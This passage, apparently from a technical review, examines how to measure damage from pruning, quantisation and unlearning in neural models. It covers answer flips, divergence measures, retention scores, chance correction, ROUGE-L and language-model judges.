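About one answer in six changed, but accuracy hardly did, because nearly as many answers went from wrong to correct as from correct to wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain the high number of corrections by the gap in probability between the model's top two options, which averaged 0.715 when the model was right and 0.493 when it was wrong. As a result, 19.9% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 12.8% of the correct ones. About 43% of the wrong answers that changed became correct, presumably because the right answer was often the model's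 second choice. With four options per question, random switching would have corrected only a third.

Pruning had a similar effect in the one model tested this way, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Removing more weights with the Wanda method, or dropping more of the last layers, steadily raised the flip rate on MMLU while accuracy changed little.

It is harder to show that the flips did any harm. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 rate longer answers out of ten. After 4-bit quantisation, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02, but the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81, even though 8.1% of its MMLU answers had flipped. They attribute such rises to noise in the ratings, but that noise also makes the falls weaker evidence of harm. They describe flips as a warning sign that may or may not be followed by visible problems.

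Perplexity can also stay steady while individual predictions change, because it averages log-probabilities. In one demonstration, Dutta and colleagues added random noise with a mean of zero to a model's log-probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 however strong the noise was, while the share of tokens that the model would have chosen correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. This overstates the danger, because the noise cancels exactly only if the outputs aren't rescaled. In a real model, the softmax function rescales the outputs so that they sum to 1, and independent noise of this size in the logits would then raise perplexity. Dutta and colleagues' measurements of quantised models are better evidence. Token log-probabilities moved up and down about equally, so the average changed much less than the individual values did.

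### How many flips does a divergence imply?

Researchers often report only a mean KL divergence. Felicio studied how many changed answers a given mean corresponds to, using 19 open language models and 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of them. The nine kinds of disturbance included quantisation, three pruning methods, layer removal and random noise in the weights. Each copy and its original predicted the next token at the same positions in the same texts, with teacher forcing.

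The flip rate was close to the mean total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.04 therefore suggests that about 4% of the top tokens have changed.

KL divergence was less consistent. A small disturbance of size ε shifts the margins in proportion to ε, but raises KL in proportion to ε², so the flip rate should grow roughly with the square root of KL:

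flip rate ≈ κ √KL

This held well for any one model and text collection, but the factor κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and collections. A mean KL of 0.01 could therefore correspond to between 1.3% and 5.7% of tokens.

Most of the variation comes from averaging KL before taking the square root. Two texts of 100 tokens can both have a mean KL of 0.01. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the average of the square roots is 0.1. In the second, one token has a KL of 1 and the others have a KL of 0, so the average of the square roots is only 0.01, and we would expect about a tenth as many flips. The GSM8K mathematics problems are more like the second text, because models are nearly certain of most tokens in their solutions.

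KL is therefore reliable for ranking compressed versions of one model on one text collection, but not for comparing figures from different papers. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the lower KL. This happened in 0.2% of pairs when the model and text were the same, and in 10.8% when both could differ. When both could differ, the copy with more flips had the lower total variation in 1.3% of pairs.

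Some of the relations did not hold on new material. Felicio preregistered predictions for eight of the models on Python code, which the earlier analysis had not used. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05, but the predicted κ was off by more than 15% in five of the models. The compression methods also stopped following a shared KL curve in all eight, although this test was so strict that most of the original data would have failed it too. For copies with half their weights pruned, KL understated the number of flips on code.

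Total variation did worse in a further test with three new models, where its ratio to the flip rate fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo on code. When Felicio used a model's results on one type of text to predict its flips on another, the median errors were 9.5% to 15.6% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL.

These results are all about compression. Felicio did not test finetuning, and expects flips and total variation to be nearly equal only where a method moves the logits in roughly random directions. Selective pruning chooses neurons for what they do, so its effects may be far from random. A researcher who has both models can skip the conversion and count the flips on retained examples, which takes no more work than calculating a divergence.

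Even an exact flip count doesn't show how much harm pruning did. Two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL on GSM8K and almost the same flip rate, but the one made by magnitude pruning lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one made with Wanda gained 4.8.

### Unlearning: damage near the forgotten class

In unlearning, it matters where the flips occur. Ha and colleagues, whose adjusted baseline appeared in the husky example, built a measure called OU@ε to detect damage close to a forgotten class. "OU" stands for over-unlearning, and ε is the largest change they allow to any pixel of a forget-set image:

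OU@ε = mean of D(p̃(x′), q(x′)) over the altered images x′

Here p̃ is the adjusted baseline (the original model's distribution without the forgotten classes), q is the unlearned model's distribution, and D is a divergence. In their main experiments, the researchers used ε = 0.03 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. They altered each image to increase the original model's error, which pushes the image towards the boundary with other classes.

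The measure needs no retained data, which is practical when the training set is unavailable, but it is only an indirect indicator of harm to retained examples. Ha and colleagues therefore also tested accuracy on the retained images closest to the forgotten class, judged by the original network's internal representation. The following results are for ResNet-18 classifiers that had to forget one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The last four models in the table are the products of four unlearning methods:

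| Model | Accuracy, all retained test images | Accuracy, nearest 2% | OU@ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 57.78% | – |
| Retrained reference | 94.71% | 81.11% | 0.238 |
| SalUn | 89.09% | 63.89% | 0.166 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 89.36% | 53.89% | 0.339 |
| UNSC | 93.92% | 75.56% | 0.158 |
| Boundary Shrink | 87.23% | 54.44% | 0.144 |

SalUn and Learn to Unlearn look equally harmful on the full set, but they differ by ten points on the 2% of images nearest the forgotten class. That subset has about 180 images, so a difference of a few points means little, but ten points is harder to dismiss.

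The choice of reference matters just as much here. On the nearest images, UNSC scores almost 18 points above the original model and more than 5 points below the retrained one. The original probably mistook some of these images for the class that was later forgotten, as with huskies and wolves. A before-and-after comparison would show a large improvement, while a comparison with the retrained model indicates remaining damage.

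OU@ε doesn't fully agree with these accuracies. Boundary Shrink scores slightly better than UNSC, although it is 21 points less accurate on the nearest images. The retrained reference scores worse than either, because OU@ε measures distance from the original model. Ha and colleagues accept this because they aim to preserve the original model's behaviour and don't treat retraining as the standard. A low OU@ε therefore indicates that a model behaves much like the original, but it can't replace a test on actual retained images. Most of the unlearning methods they compared retrain or adjust weights instead of removing them, so we don't yet know how pruning would score.

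### Unlearning: how far the damage spreads

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage to language models changes with distance from the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages each from every topic, 100 sets in all. They used three methods to unlearn each set separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For every unlearned model, they divided perplexity after unlearning by perplexity before, on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics.

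The average perplexity ratio fell with distance from the forget set for all six combinations of model and method. This was clearest for gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget set less probable and has no term to protect anything else. In Llama, it multiplied perplexity by an average of 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 on passages about other topics.

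The two gentler methods raised perplexity on the forget set itself by only 5% to 65%. A method may therefore do little damage simply because it forgets little. Su and colleagues correct for this with a ratio of logarithms:

ρ = ln(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) / ln(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A value of 0 means the damage stayed within the forget set, and 1 means the evaluation set was damaged just as much. The formula gives about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for the others when applied to the average ratios for gradient ascent in Llama.

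A rise in perplexity need not mean a loss of knowledge, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages, though only for gradient ascent in Llama. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The order is the same as for perplexity, but the 0.7-point difference between the same topic and other topics could well be noise. The drops in accuracy also look milder than the rises in perplexity. Some of the rise in perplexity probably reflects a general decline in predicting text, which a multiple-choice test may barely measure.

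Distance can also help predict damage before unlearning. Su and colleagues represented each passage as a vector and trained a model to predict ρ from 80 features of the texts. The distance between the average vectors of the forget and evaluation sets was the strongest single feature. In Llama, predictions based on such average vectors alone had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the measured damage, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Topic distance is therefore a useful but incomplete guide, and some topics were more vulnerable than others at a similar distance.

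None of the three methods prunes the network. Damage from pruning may also decline with distance from the unlearned material, but topic might be the wrong measure of that distance. Neurons that respond to program code could also respond to brackets and indentation, in which case pruning them might harm the model's performance on a table of chemical formulas more than on an essay about software.

### Testing at several distances

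If damage is concentrated near the target, a single retain score depends on how many nearby examples the test set contains. Suppose 12% of answers flip on 100 examples close to the forget set and 3% flip on 900 distant ones. The overall flip rate is 3.9%, which describes neither group well. With separate rates, the 3% on distant examples estimates the general damage, and the additional 9 points on nearby examples are the local damage.

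For a model that has to forget programming, the nearest set might contain pseudocode, web-page markup and structured data. Mathematics and technical writing could form an intermediate set, and fiction or news a distant one. Researchers should choose these sets before pruning, because choosing afterwards makes it too easy to pick examples that support a particular conclusion. They can judge distance using the original model or the texts. Each set also has to be large enough to detect the damage they are looking for.

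Each set's results should count separately the answers that change from correct to wrong, from wrong to correct and from one wrong answer to another, and include a divergence to measure shifts that don't change the answer. The nearest set needs the most careful interpretation, because the ideal model would change some answers there too. Comparing against a retrained reference, if one exists, is most useful on that set.

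## What does a retention score measure?

A retention score summarises how much performance a model keeps outside the forget set. Researchers use this name and close variants for at least three quantities: the unlearned model's accuracy, the ratio of that accuracy to the original model's, and composites of several metrics. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean almost no damage under one definition and a serious loss under another.

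### Accuracy after unlearning

Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, introduced KnowUnDo, a benchmark that divides the facts about a single book or person into those to forget and those to keep. For an invented author, the model should forget the parents, email and address, but keep the name, genre, birth details and awards. Their Retention Success is the accuracy on the n questions to keep:

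Retention Success = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[the model's most probable answer to question i is correct]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't include the original model's score, so a score of 0.70 could be a drop from 0.72 or from 0.95. The score also reflects only damage to knowledge close to the target, since the questions concern the same people and books as the forget set. Tian and colleagues test more distant knowledge separately, with general exams such as MMLU.

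The Retention Score in *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is also a score after unlearning, but what it measures depends on the benchmark. It is accuracy on FaithUn, which asks multiple-choice questions about celebrities, and word overlap (ROUGE-L) on TOFU. Retention Scores from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared.

The "retain rate" in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) also uses ROUGE-L, but its reference texts are the pretrained model's own answers. It therefore measures resemblance to the pretrained model, and an unlearned model that repeats one of that model's mistakes word for word gets the maximum score for that answer.

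### Ratios and their baseline

The ratio answers the question that accuracy alone leaves open:

retention = score after / score before

A fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75. So does a fall from 8% to 6%, which might be two questions out of 100.

The denominator of a retention score can come from a retrained model instead of the original. *MPRU* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, compares accuracy on the retained classes with both a retrained reference and the model before unlearning. The two comparisons can give opposite results. In Ha and colleagues' test on the images nearest to a forgotten class, the UNSC method's retention is 1.31 relative to the original model and 0.93 relative to the retrained one.

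### Composite scores

TOFU's Model Utility combines nine numbers. Maini and colleagues calculate three metrics (answer probability, ROUGE-L and the rescaled truth ratio) on three sets of questions (the other invented authors, real authors and world facts). They then take the harmonic mean:

Model Utility = 9 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₉)

The harmonic mean was chosen over the ordinary mean so that one very low score would not be hidden in the average. With eight scores of 0.80 and one of 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.72 and the harmonic mean is 0.30.

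The harmonic mean can also rise when most of the scores fall. If the lowest score rises from 0.05 to 0.10 while the other eight fall from 0.80 to 0.60, utility rises from 0.30 to 0.39. A reader needs to see the nine individual scores to notice this.

The components also differ in the score a model would get without knowing any of the answers. For questions about real authors and world facts, Maini and colleagues divide the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed choices. A model that assigns equal probability to each of four choices would score 0.25 on that component.

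Other papers build their composites differently. "Model Utility" in *GRACE* (2026) is the harmonic mean of ROUGE-L, answer probability and a measure of semantic similarity, with no truth ratio. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) combines Model Utility with a fluency score. Harmonic Success in *GRAIL* (2025) combines retention with forgetting, so it can rise because the model forgot more.

Composite scores that include forgetting are especially easy to misread as retention scores. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes the harmonic mean of memorisation, privacy and utility scores, where a high memorisation score means that the model reproduces little of the forget set. The paper's Llama-3.2-1B model scored 0.18 before any unlearning, when it had lost nothing, while a reference model trained without the forget set scored 0.72. Utility was 0.61 for both. An unlearned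 model with a utility of 0.58 has therefore kept nearly everything, but readers can only tell this by comparing 0.58 with the original 0.61.

The geometric mean is stricter still, because a single zero makes the result zero. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), one method scored 0.000 on a set of news articles because it did badly on privacy, so that score doesn't show how much other knowledge survived.

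A utility score can also rise without the model becoming more useful. Choi, Kim and colleagues found that utility fell as they made the training steps larger, then rose slightly at the largest sizes. They call this rise misleading because the model had started to repeat phrases such as "I don't know", which fluency metrics penalise only weakly.

### Seven scores for one pruned model

Suppose an engineer prunes a language model and gives it three tests of 100 questions each. One test requires output in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The model's score on that test rises, perhaps because it learned the format during finetuning after pruning.

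| Test | Score from guessing | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, four options | 25% | 45% | 35% | 0.78 |
| Arithmetic, written answer | 0% | 60% | 12% | 0.20 |
| Valid JSON | 0% | 30% | 60% | 2.00 |

All of the following could appear in a paper as the model's retention:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | (0.78 + 0.20 + 2.00) / 3 | 0.99 |
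| Ratio of the mean accuracies | 35.7% / 45% | 0.79 |
| Capped mean, which counts ratios above 1 as 1 | (0.78 + 0.20 + 1) / 3 | 0.66 |
| Capped mean after correction for guessing | (0.50 + 0.20 + 1) / 3 | 0.57 |
| Mean accuracy after pruning | (35% + 12% + 60%) / 3 | 0.36 |
| Harmonic mean of the accuracies after pruning | 3 / (1/0.35 + 1/0.12 + 1/0.60) | 0.23 |
| Worst case, the lowest ratio | min(0.78, 0.20, 2.00) | 0.20 |

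The mean of the ratios shows almost no damage from pruning, even though the model's arithmetic score fell by four fifths. In the mean, the improvement in JSON offsets the losses in both arithmetic and knowledge.

### Correcting for chance

The knowledge ratio of 0.78 is too generous, because guessing alone would have scored 25%. The chance-corrected form subtracts the chance floor κ from both scores:

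corrected retention = (score after − κ) / (score before − κ)

For the knowledge test this gives (35 − 25) / (45 − 25) = 0.50. The reason for subtracting is easy to derive. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)κ, so k = (s − κ) / (1 − κ)

Dividing k after pruning by k before cancels the factor 1 − κ and leaves the corrected ratio. This ratio therefore estimates how much of the known material survived, assuming that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. Real models often have partial knowledge or prefer one option letter, so the estimate is rough. It can also be negative if the score after pruning is below chance.

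Correcting for guessing can change the conclusion. When Yang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Qwen-2.5 forget facts about celebrities, its Retention Score on FaithUn fell from 74.78 to 36.21. The questions have three options, so guessing scores about 33.3, and the corrected ratio is 0.07. Without the correction, the ratio is 0.48, and it would look as if about half the retained knowledge had survived. The average over five general benchmarks fell by only 1.9 points, from 55.47 to 53.55, so the damage was concentrated near the target, as in the earlier experiments on distance.

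*SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes an entry in an unlearning competition that used two model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU accuracy fell from 50.9% to 27.5%, which the paper calls catastrophic. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 27% to 24%, which the paper considers acceptable. After unlearning, both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the smaller one lost less because it had started only two points above that level.

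### Removing layers from four small models

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the correction matters across several skills. The researchers removed whole transformer blocks, each made up of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, from four language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their aim was compression rather than unlearning, so there was no forget set and every loss was a side effect.

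Dhoka and colleagues removed the blocks that changed their input least, measured by the angle between the input and output vectors. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B lost 2 of 16 blocks, SmolLM2-1.7B lost 4 of 24 and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 7 of 28. They chose these numbers so that each model was damaged but still measurable, because removing four blocks from Llama had left five of the six skills at chance level. The models can therefore be compared by the order in which their skills break, but not by the size of the damage.

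The six skills were:

- structured output, which means writing JSON that fits a given specification
- function calling, which means naming the right software function with the right arguments
- instruction following
- mathematics, tested with the GSM8K word problems
- safety, the average of the refusal rate on 100 unsafe requests and the compliance rate on 100 harmless ones
- knowledge, tested with 300 four-option MMLU questions

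Safety has a chance floor of 0.5, because a model that refuses everything gets one half completely right and the other completely wrong. The results, as shares of the unpruned score, were:

| Skill | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
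| Safety, raw | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Safety, corrected | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge, raw | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Knowledge, corrected | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

By raw score, safety and knowledge are the two best-preserved skills in every model. After correction, this is true only of Qwen. Llama kept 0.76 of its knowledge score but did no better than guessing.

The correction also weakened the more general finding that pruning damaged skills in a similar order in all four models. Dhoka and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and near 0 if they have nothing in common. The correction lowered W from 0.92 to 0.62. Some of the original agreement arose because the two tests with chance floors looked robust in every model. Function calling and mathematics were still among the most damaged skills in every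 model, but the order of the others varied.

Llama's −0.05 is itself unreliable. The published figures imply that the unpruned model answered about 97 of the 300 questions correctly and the pruned one about 74, when guessing would be expected to get 75. The denominator, the unpruned model's margin over chance, is therefore only 22 questions. Three more correct answers after pruning would have raised the corrected ratio by 0.14, but the raw ratio by only 0.03. Correcting for chance removes a bias and makes the noise from a weak baseline more visible. If the original model is barely above chance, the test can't show whether pruning did any harm, and an easier test would help more than a better formula.

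### Ratios above 1

Dhoka and colleagues then finetuned the pruned models on examples of the tested skills, a step called healing. One version of Llama reached 2.02 times its unpruned score on structured output, because the original had been poor at it. Its mathematics score fell to 0.43 of the original. The plain mean of its six raw ratios is 1.02, which would suggest no overall loss.

Their main measures avoid this. For n skills with ratios r₁ to rₙ, they are

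capped mean = (1/n) Σᵢ min(rᵢ, 1)

worst case = min(r₁, …, rₙ)

The healed Llama has a capped mean of 0.83 and a worst case of 0.43. Capping biases the mean slightly downward. If two models are equally good, one will still score slightly higher on some tests and slightly lower on others by chance. Capping discards the gains and keeps the losses, so the mean comes out a little below 1.

Even a capped mean can hide a trade-off between skills. When Dhoka and colleagues healed SmolLM2 with about 4.5 times as much data, its mathematics score rose from 0.15 to 0.34 of the original, while its function-calling score fell from 0.93 to 0.77. The capped mean rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. The worst case, which depends only on the weakest skill, rose from 0.15 to 0.34.

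A gain can also offset a loss within a single test. Unpruned Qwen refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After healing with a mixture that contained no safety data, the model refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. These changes nearly cancelled out in the balanced safety score, which had a retention of 0.99. Dhoka and colleagues recommend reading the two refusal rates separately.

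The mathematics examples used for healing came from the training set of GSM8K, the same benchmark used for the test, so the recovery may not extend to other kinds of mathematics. The test sets were also small, so each skill's score has a margin of error of about ±0.1.

### When more pruning seems to do less harm

A ratio can mean little without its baseline, as an example from Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) shows. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, they demonstrated their evaluation software, AuditKIT, by comparing three pruned versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the original on yes-or-no questions. The version with 20% pruning kept 0.411 of the original score, the 40% version kept 0.726 and the 60% version kept 0.630.

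These figures are not evidence that heavier pruning preserves more. Arora and colleagues used 100 questions and one run per model, and did not keep the original model's score, which may have been near chance. Someone else made the pruned versions, which may have been finetuned differently afterwards. Arora and colleagues do not interpret the ratios as an effect of pruning.

The answer format may explain part of the pattern. An output counted only if it began with "yes" or "no". Even if the original model had scored 100%, a retention of 0.411 would mean a score of 41%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Many outputs may have started with some other word, or the model may have strongly favoured the wrong answer.

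In one test, Llama-2-13B classified film reviews and scored 58% when its output had to match the label, but 91% when the software first extracted the label from the text. A retention score can therefore fall because the model words its answers differently.

### Multiple choice and generated answers

In the study of layer removal, mathematics scores fell almost to zero, while SmolLM2 kept 0.68 of its knowledge score even after correction for chance. This gap may reflect the format of the tests as well as their subjects. The knowledge test compares the likelihoods of four answer letters, while the mathematics test requires the model to write a solution and reach the right number.

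Choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer because the correct option only needs a higher logit than the other options, not the whole vocabulary. Suppose a pruned model is asked for the capital of Portugal and gives "Lisbon" a logit of 5, "Madrid" 3, "Porto" 2 and "Rome" 1. It also gives a logit of 6 to "capital", a word from the question. If the evaluator compares only the four cities, the model is right by a margin of 2. If the model writes its own answer with greedy decoding, it starts with "capital".

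*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares written and multiple-choice answers to the same questions. It takes the questions that the unpruned model could answer in both forms and calculates a dissociation rate, the share that the pruned model can still answer as multiple choice but not in writing. Pruning often removed the ability to write the answer first, while the model could still pick the right option. A multiple-choice test alone would have counted these questions as retained.

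Retention also depends on the length of the answer, because errors accumulate. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 98% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer. If the steps are independent, the model solves 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of such problems. If pruning lowers the success rate per step to 85%, the model solves only 0.85²⁰ ≈ 4%. The same damage to each step therefore gives a retention score of 0.87 for a single step and 0.06 for the whole problem.

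He, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a related explanation in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*. They found that pruning disturbed activations and logits relatively little, but that converting logits to probabilities amplified the changes, which then persisted from token to token. The probabilities of the answer options in multiple-choice tests stayed more stable. But this amplification can't be the whole explanation for greedy decoding, because softmax never changes the order of the logits. Greedy decoding chooses a different token only if pruning has already given that token the highest logit.

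Some of the loss is also in the skills themselves. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that, after further training, pruned models recovered classification more readily than written reasoning, and attributes the gap to lasting losses in arithmetic and in tracking syntax such as parentheses. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) describes a more complete failure with methods that skip layers depending on the input. When these methods skipped 20% of layers, models that write out their reasoning produced repetitive, incoherent text until they reached the length limit.

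A model that fails a test requiring written answers may have lost less ability than its low score implies. In Dhoka and colleagues' tests, only 6% of Llama's function calls after pruning were well-formed enough for software to read. Its score of zero shows that it could no longer make usable calls, but not whether it could still recognise the right function. Asking it to choose the function from a list would help to test this.

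The retained questions in an unlearning experiment can also be asked in both forms, as written-answer and multiple-choice questions. The dissociation rate then needs its own correction for guessing. Suppose a model fails to write the answers to 40 questions. If it guesses at random among four options, it will still pick the right one for about 10 of them. Only a count clearly above 10 indicates that the model can still identify answers it no longer writes.

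## What does ROUGE-L measure, and when is it wrong?

Unlearning benchmarks mostly use ROUGE-L to score a model's written answers. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in 2004 as part of a software package for evaluating summaries. It counts the words that an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Like the length-normalised probability, it gives every word equal weight, so it can give a wrong answer a high score or a correct answer a low one.

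### The longest common subsequence

The "L" stands for the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. "The cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on a mat" share the subsequence "the cat on mat", which has four words.

Software finds this length by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two texts. Let L(i, j) be the length for the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the output, with L = 0 if either is empty. Then

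L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if word i of the reference equals word j of the output

L(i, j) = max( L(i−1, j), L(i, j−1) ) otherwise

If the reference has m words, the output has n words and the longest common subsequence has ℓ words, there are three possible scores:

recall = ℓ / m

precision = ℓ / n

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2ℓ / (m + n)

TOFU and evaluations modelled on it use ROUGE-L recall, while MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether models reproduce books and news articles, uses ROUGE-L F1. The choice matters when outputs differ in length. Adding words to an output can't lower its recall, because the original common subsequence is still there, but every extra word that doesn't match lowers precision and F1.

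Suppose the question is where an author was born, and the reference is "The author was born in Lima in 1962", which has eight words:

| Output | Correct? | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author was born in Oslo in 1962 | no | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Lima | yes | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| The author was born in Oslo or Lima or Cairo or Quito or Delhi in 1962 | no | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
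| I cannot say where the author was born | no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

By recall and F1, the only correct answer comes last, behind a refusal. The list of five cities gets perfect recall.

The results change again if the reference is just "Lima". Recall then depends only on whether that word appears in the output, which is a reasonable test of the fact unless the output denies it. The correct full sentence would have a recall of 1.00 but an F1 of 0.22. Readers therefore need to know which variant of ROUGE-L a paper reports and how long its references typically are.

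### False damage and false retention

Suppose an unpruned model answers many such questions in the exact words of the reference. One pruned version gives only the correct city each time, and another writes the full sentence with the wrong city. By ROUGE-L recall, the first version keeps 13% of the unpruned model's performance and the second keeps 88%, even though only the first gets the birthplaces right. On a forget set, the second version would appear to have forgotten almost nothing, despite getting every birthplace wrong.

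*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with the reference "The capital of France is Paris". "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.50, "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17, and "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. Part of the gap comes from how the software treats capitals and punctuation. If "The" and "the" count as the same word and commas are ignored, the two correct answers score 0.67 and 0.50, still below the wrong answer.

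*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2025) gives examples of both kinds of error in real outputs. The paper uses weights saved earlier in training to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget some of TOFU's invented authors. In the retain-set examples, the model's answers had the right meaning but different wording from the reference, so their low ROUGE-L scores wrongly suggested damage. In the forget-set examples, the model kept the form of the reference but got the fact wrong, so the scores wrongly suggested that it still knew the answer. Because these examples were selected, they don't show how often the errors occur.

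Shared wording also gives ROUGE-L something like a chance floor, a score that a model can reach without knowing the answer. Rezaei and colleagues' TOFU reference models, which were finetuned without the forget set, scored between 0.37 and 0.40 on questions about the forget-set authors, presumably because they had learned the style of the answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.39 when finetuned this way and 0.99 when finetuned on all the authors. If the floor is similar for retained authors, a fall from 0.99 to 0.69 leaves 70% of the raw score but only half of the margin above the floor.

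### Language models as judges

An evaluator can replace word counting with another language model that reads the question, the reference and the output, and decides whether the output is correct. Singh and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash this way. Their questions were about lesser-known historical facts, such as details of the Salem witch trials, and the correct answers were names, dates and places. They had six people check Gemini's verdicts on 360 outputs.

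They then compared ROUGE-L with the human judgments, trying different cutoffs for the score at which an answer counts as correct. ROUGE-L agreed poorly with the human raters, while the judge agreed with them almost perfectly. The human raters were unanimous on 96.7% of the outputs, and pairs of raters agreed with each other 97.8% of the time on average.

The study probably makes the judge look somewhat better than it is, because the raters saw its verdict before giving their own. The outputs were also answers to forget-set questions, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about retained knowledge. The references were very short, too. For example, the reference for how long the space shuttle Challenger flew before it broke apart is "73s", which shares no word with "73 seconds". Full-sentence references like TOFU's would change the mix of errors, with more undeserved credit for shared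 wording.

When Singh and colleagues tried two other prompts for the judge, the scores of the models they checked did not change. Switching the judge to a newer Gemini model changed the scores by at most one point, but two models from the same family may share the same errors. On another benchmark, RWKU, about 1% of the judge's calls failed or returned something other than yes or no, and the researchers removed the affected questions. Removing them could bias a comparison if garbled outputs cause more of the failures.

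A judge's instructions can also suit one test set better than another. Singh and colleagues' judge marks an answer as correct if the model refuses but still reveals the key fact. That makes sense on a forget set, where any leak matters, but on a retain set it would hide the refusal. The judge also looks for every key piece of information in the reference, so it might reject "Lima" in the earlier example because the year is missing, even though the question asked only for the place.

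Rezaei and colleagues instead had their judge, GPT-4o, choose which of several candidate answers was closest in meaning to the model's output. The candidates were the correct answer, the reference model's answer and some wrong answers. GPT-4o could also reject the output as incoherent or unrelated to all the candidates. In a manual check of 200 outputs, GPT-4o's choice matched a human evaluator's 96% of the time, but all 200 came from a model unlearned with one method. If several candidates were equally close, GPT-4o had to choose the first on the list, so their order could affect the result.

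The judge's ratings differed widely for two methods with nearly the same ROUGE-L score. After unlearning with UNDIAL, which finetunes a model on altered versions of its own outputs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.41 on the forget set. One version of Rezaei and colleagues' own method scored 0.40. Both scores were close to the reference model's 0.39, so by this measure the two methods forgot about equally well. The judge, however, classified 46% of the answers as forgotten with UNDIAL and 82% with the other method. An error rate of about 4% can't explain the 36-point gap.

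### Refusals, length and incoherent text

A refusal on a retain set means the model has lost an answer it should have kept, but its ROUGE-L score depends on how much of the question it repeats. Against the Lima reference, "No idea" scores 0, while "I cannot say where the author was born" has a recall of 0.50.

Frequent refusals can push ROUGE-L on a forget set below the reference model's score. RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on the forget set, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 0.19, compared with 0.39 for the reference model. Rezaei and colleagues report that RMU often makes models refuse questions about the forgotten authors. A reference model would usually make up an answer in the familiar style, so RMU's lower score doesn't mean that the model forgot more thoroughly. The judge rated only 12% of RMU's answers as closest to the reference model's.

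Refusals can also spread to retained questions without lowering the average ROUGE-L score much. Singh and colleagues' unlearning method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" on the forget set. They checked 4,000 answers to retained questions and never found that exact phrase, but 3.4% were refusals in other words and 0.8% repeated words from a refusal. Together these made up 0.5% of the answers about space missions and 9.0% of those about topics close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain. A search for "No idea" would have missed all of them, and they could have lowered an average ROUGE-L score by only a few points.

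Decoding settings also affect ROUGE-L. With greedy decoding, a higher limit on output length can raise recall but can't lower it. A pruned model that no longer stops after its answer may therefore gain recall from the extra text while losing precision. An evaluator should use the same limit before and after pruning and report the average output length. If the model samples its words at random, ROUGE-L varies between runs even without pruning, and the evaluator needs several runs of the unpruned model to measure that variation.

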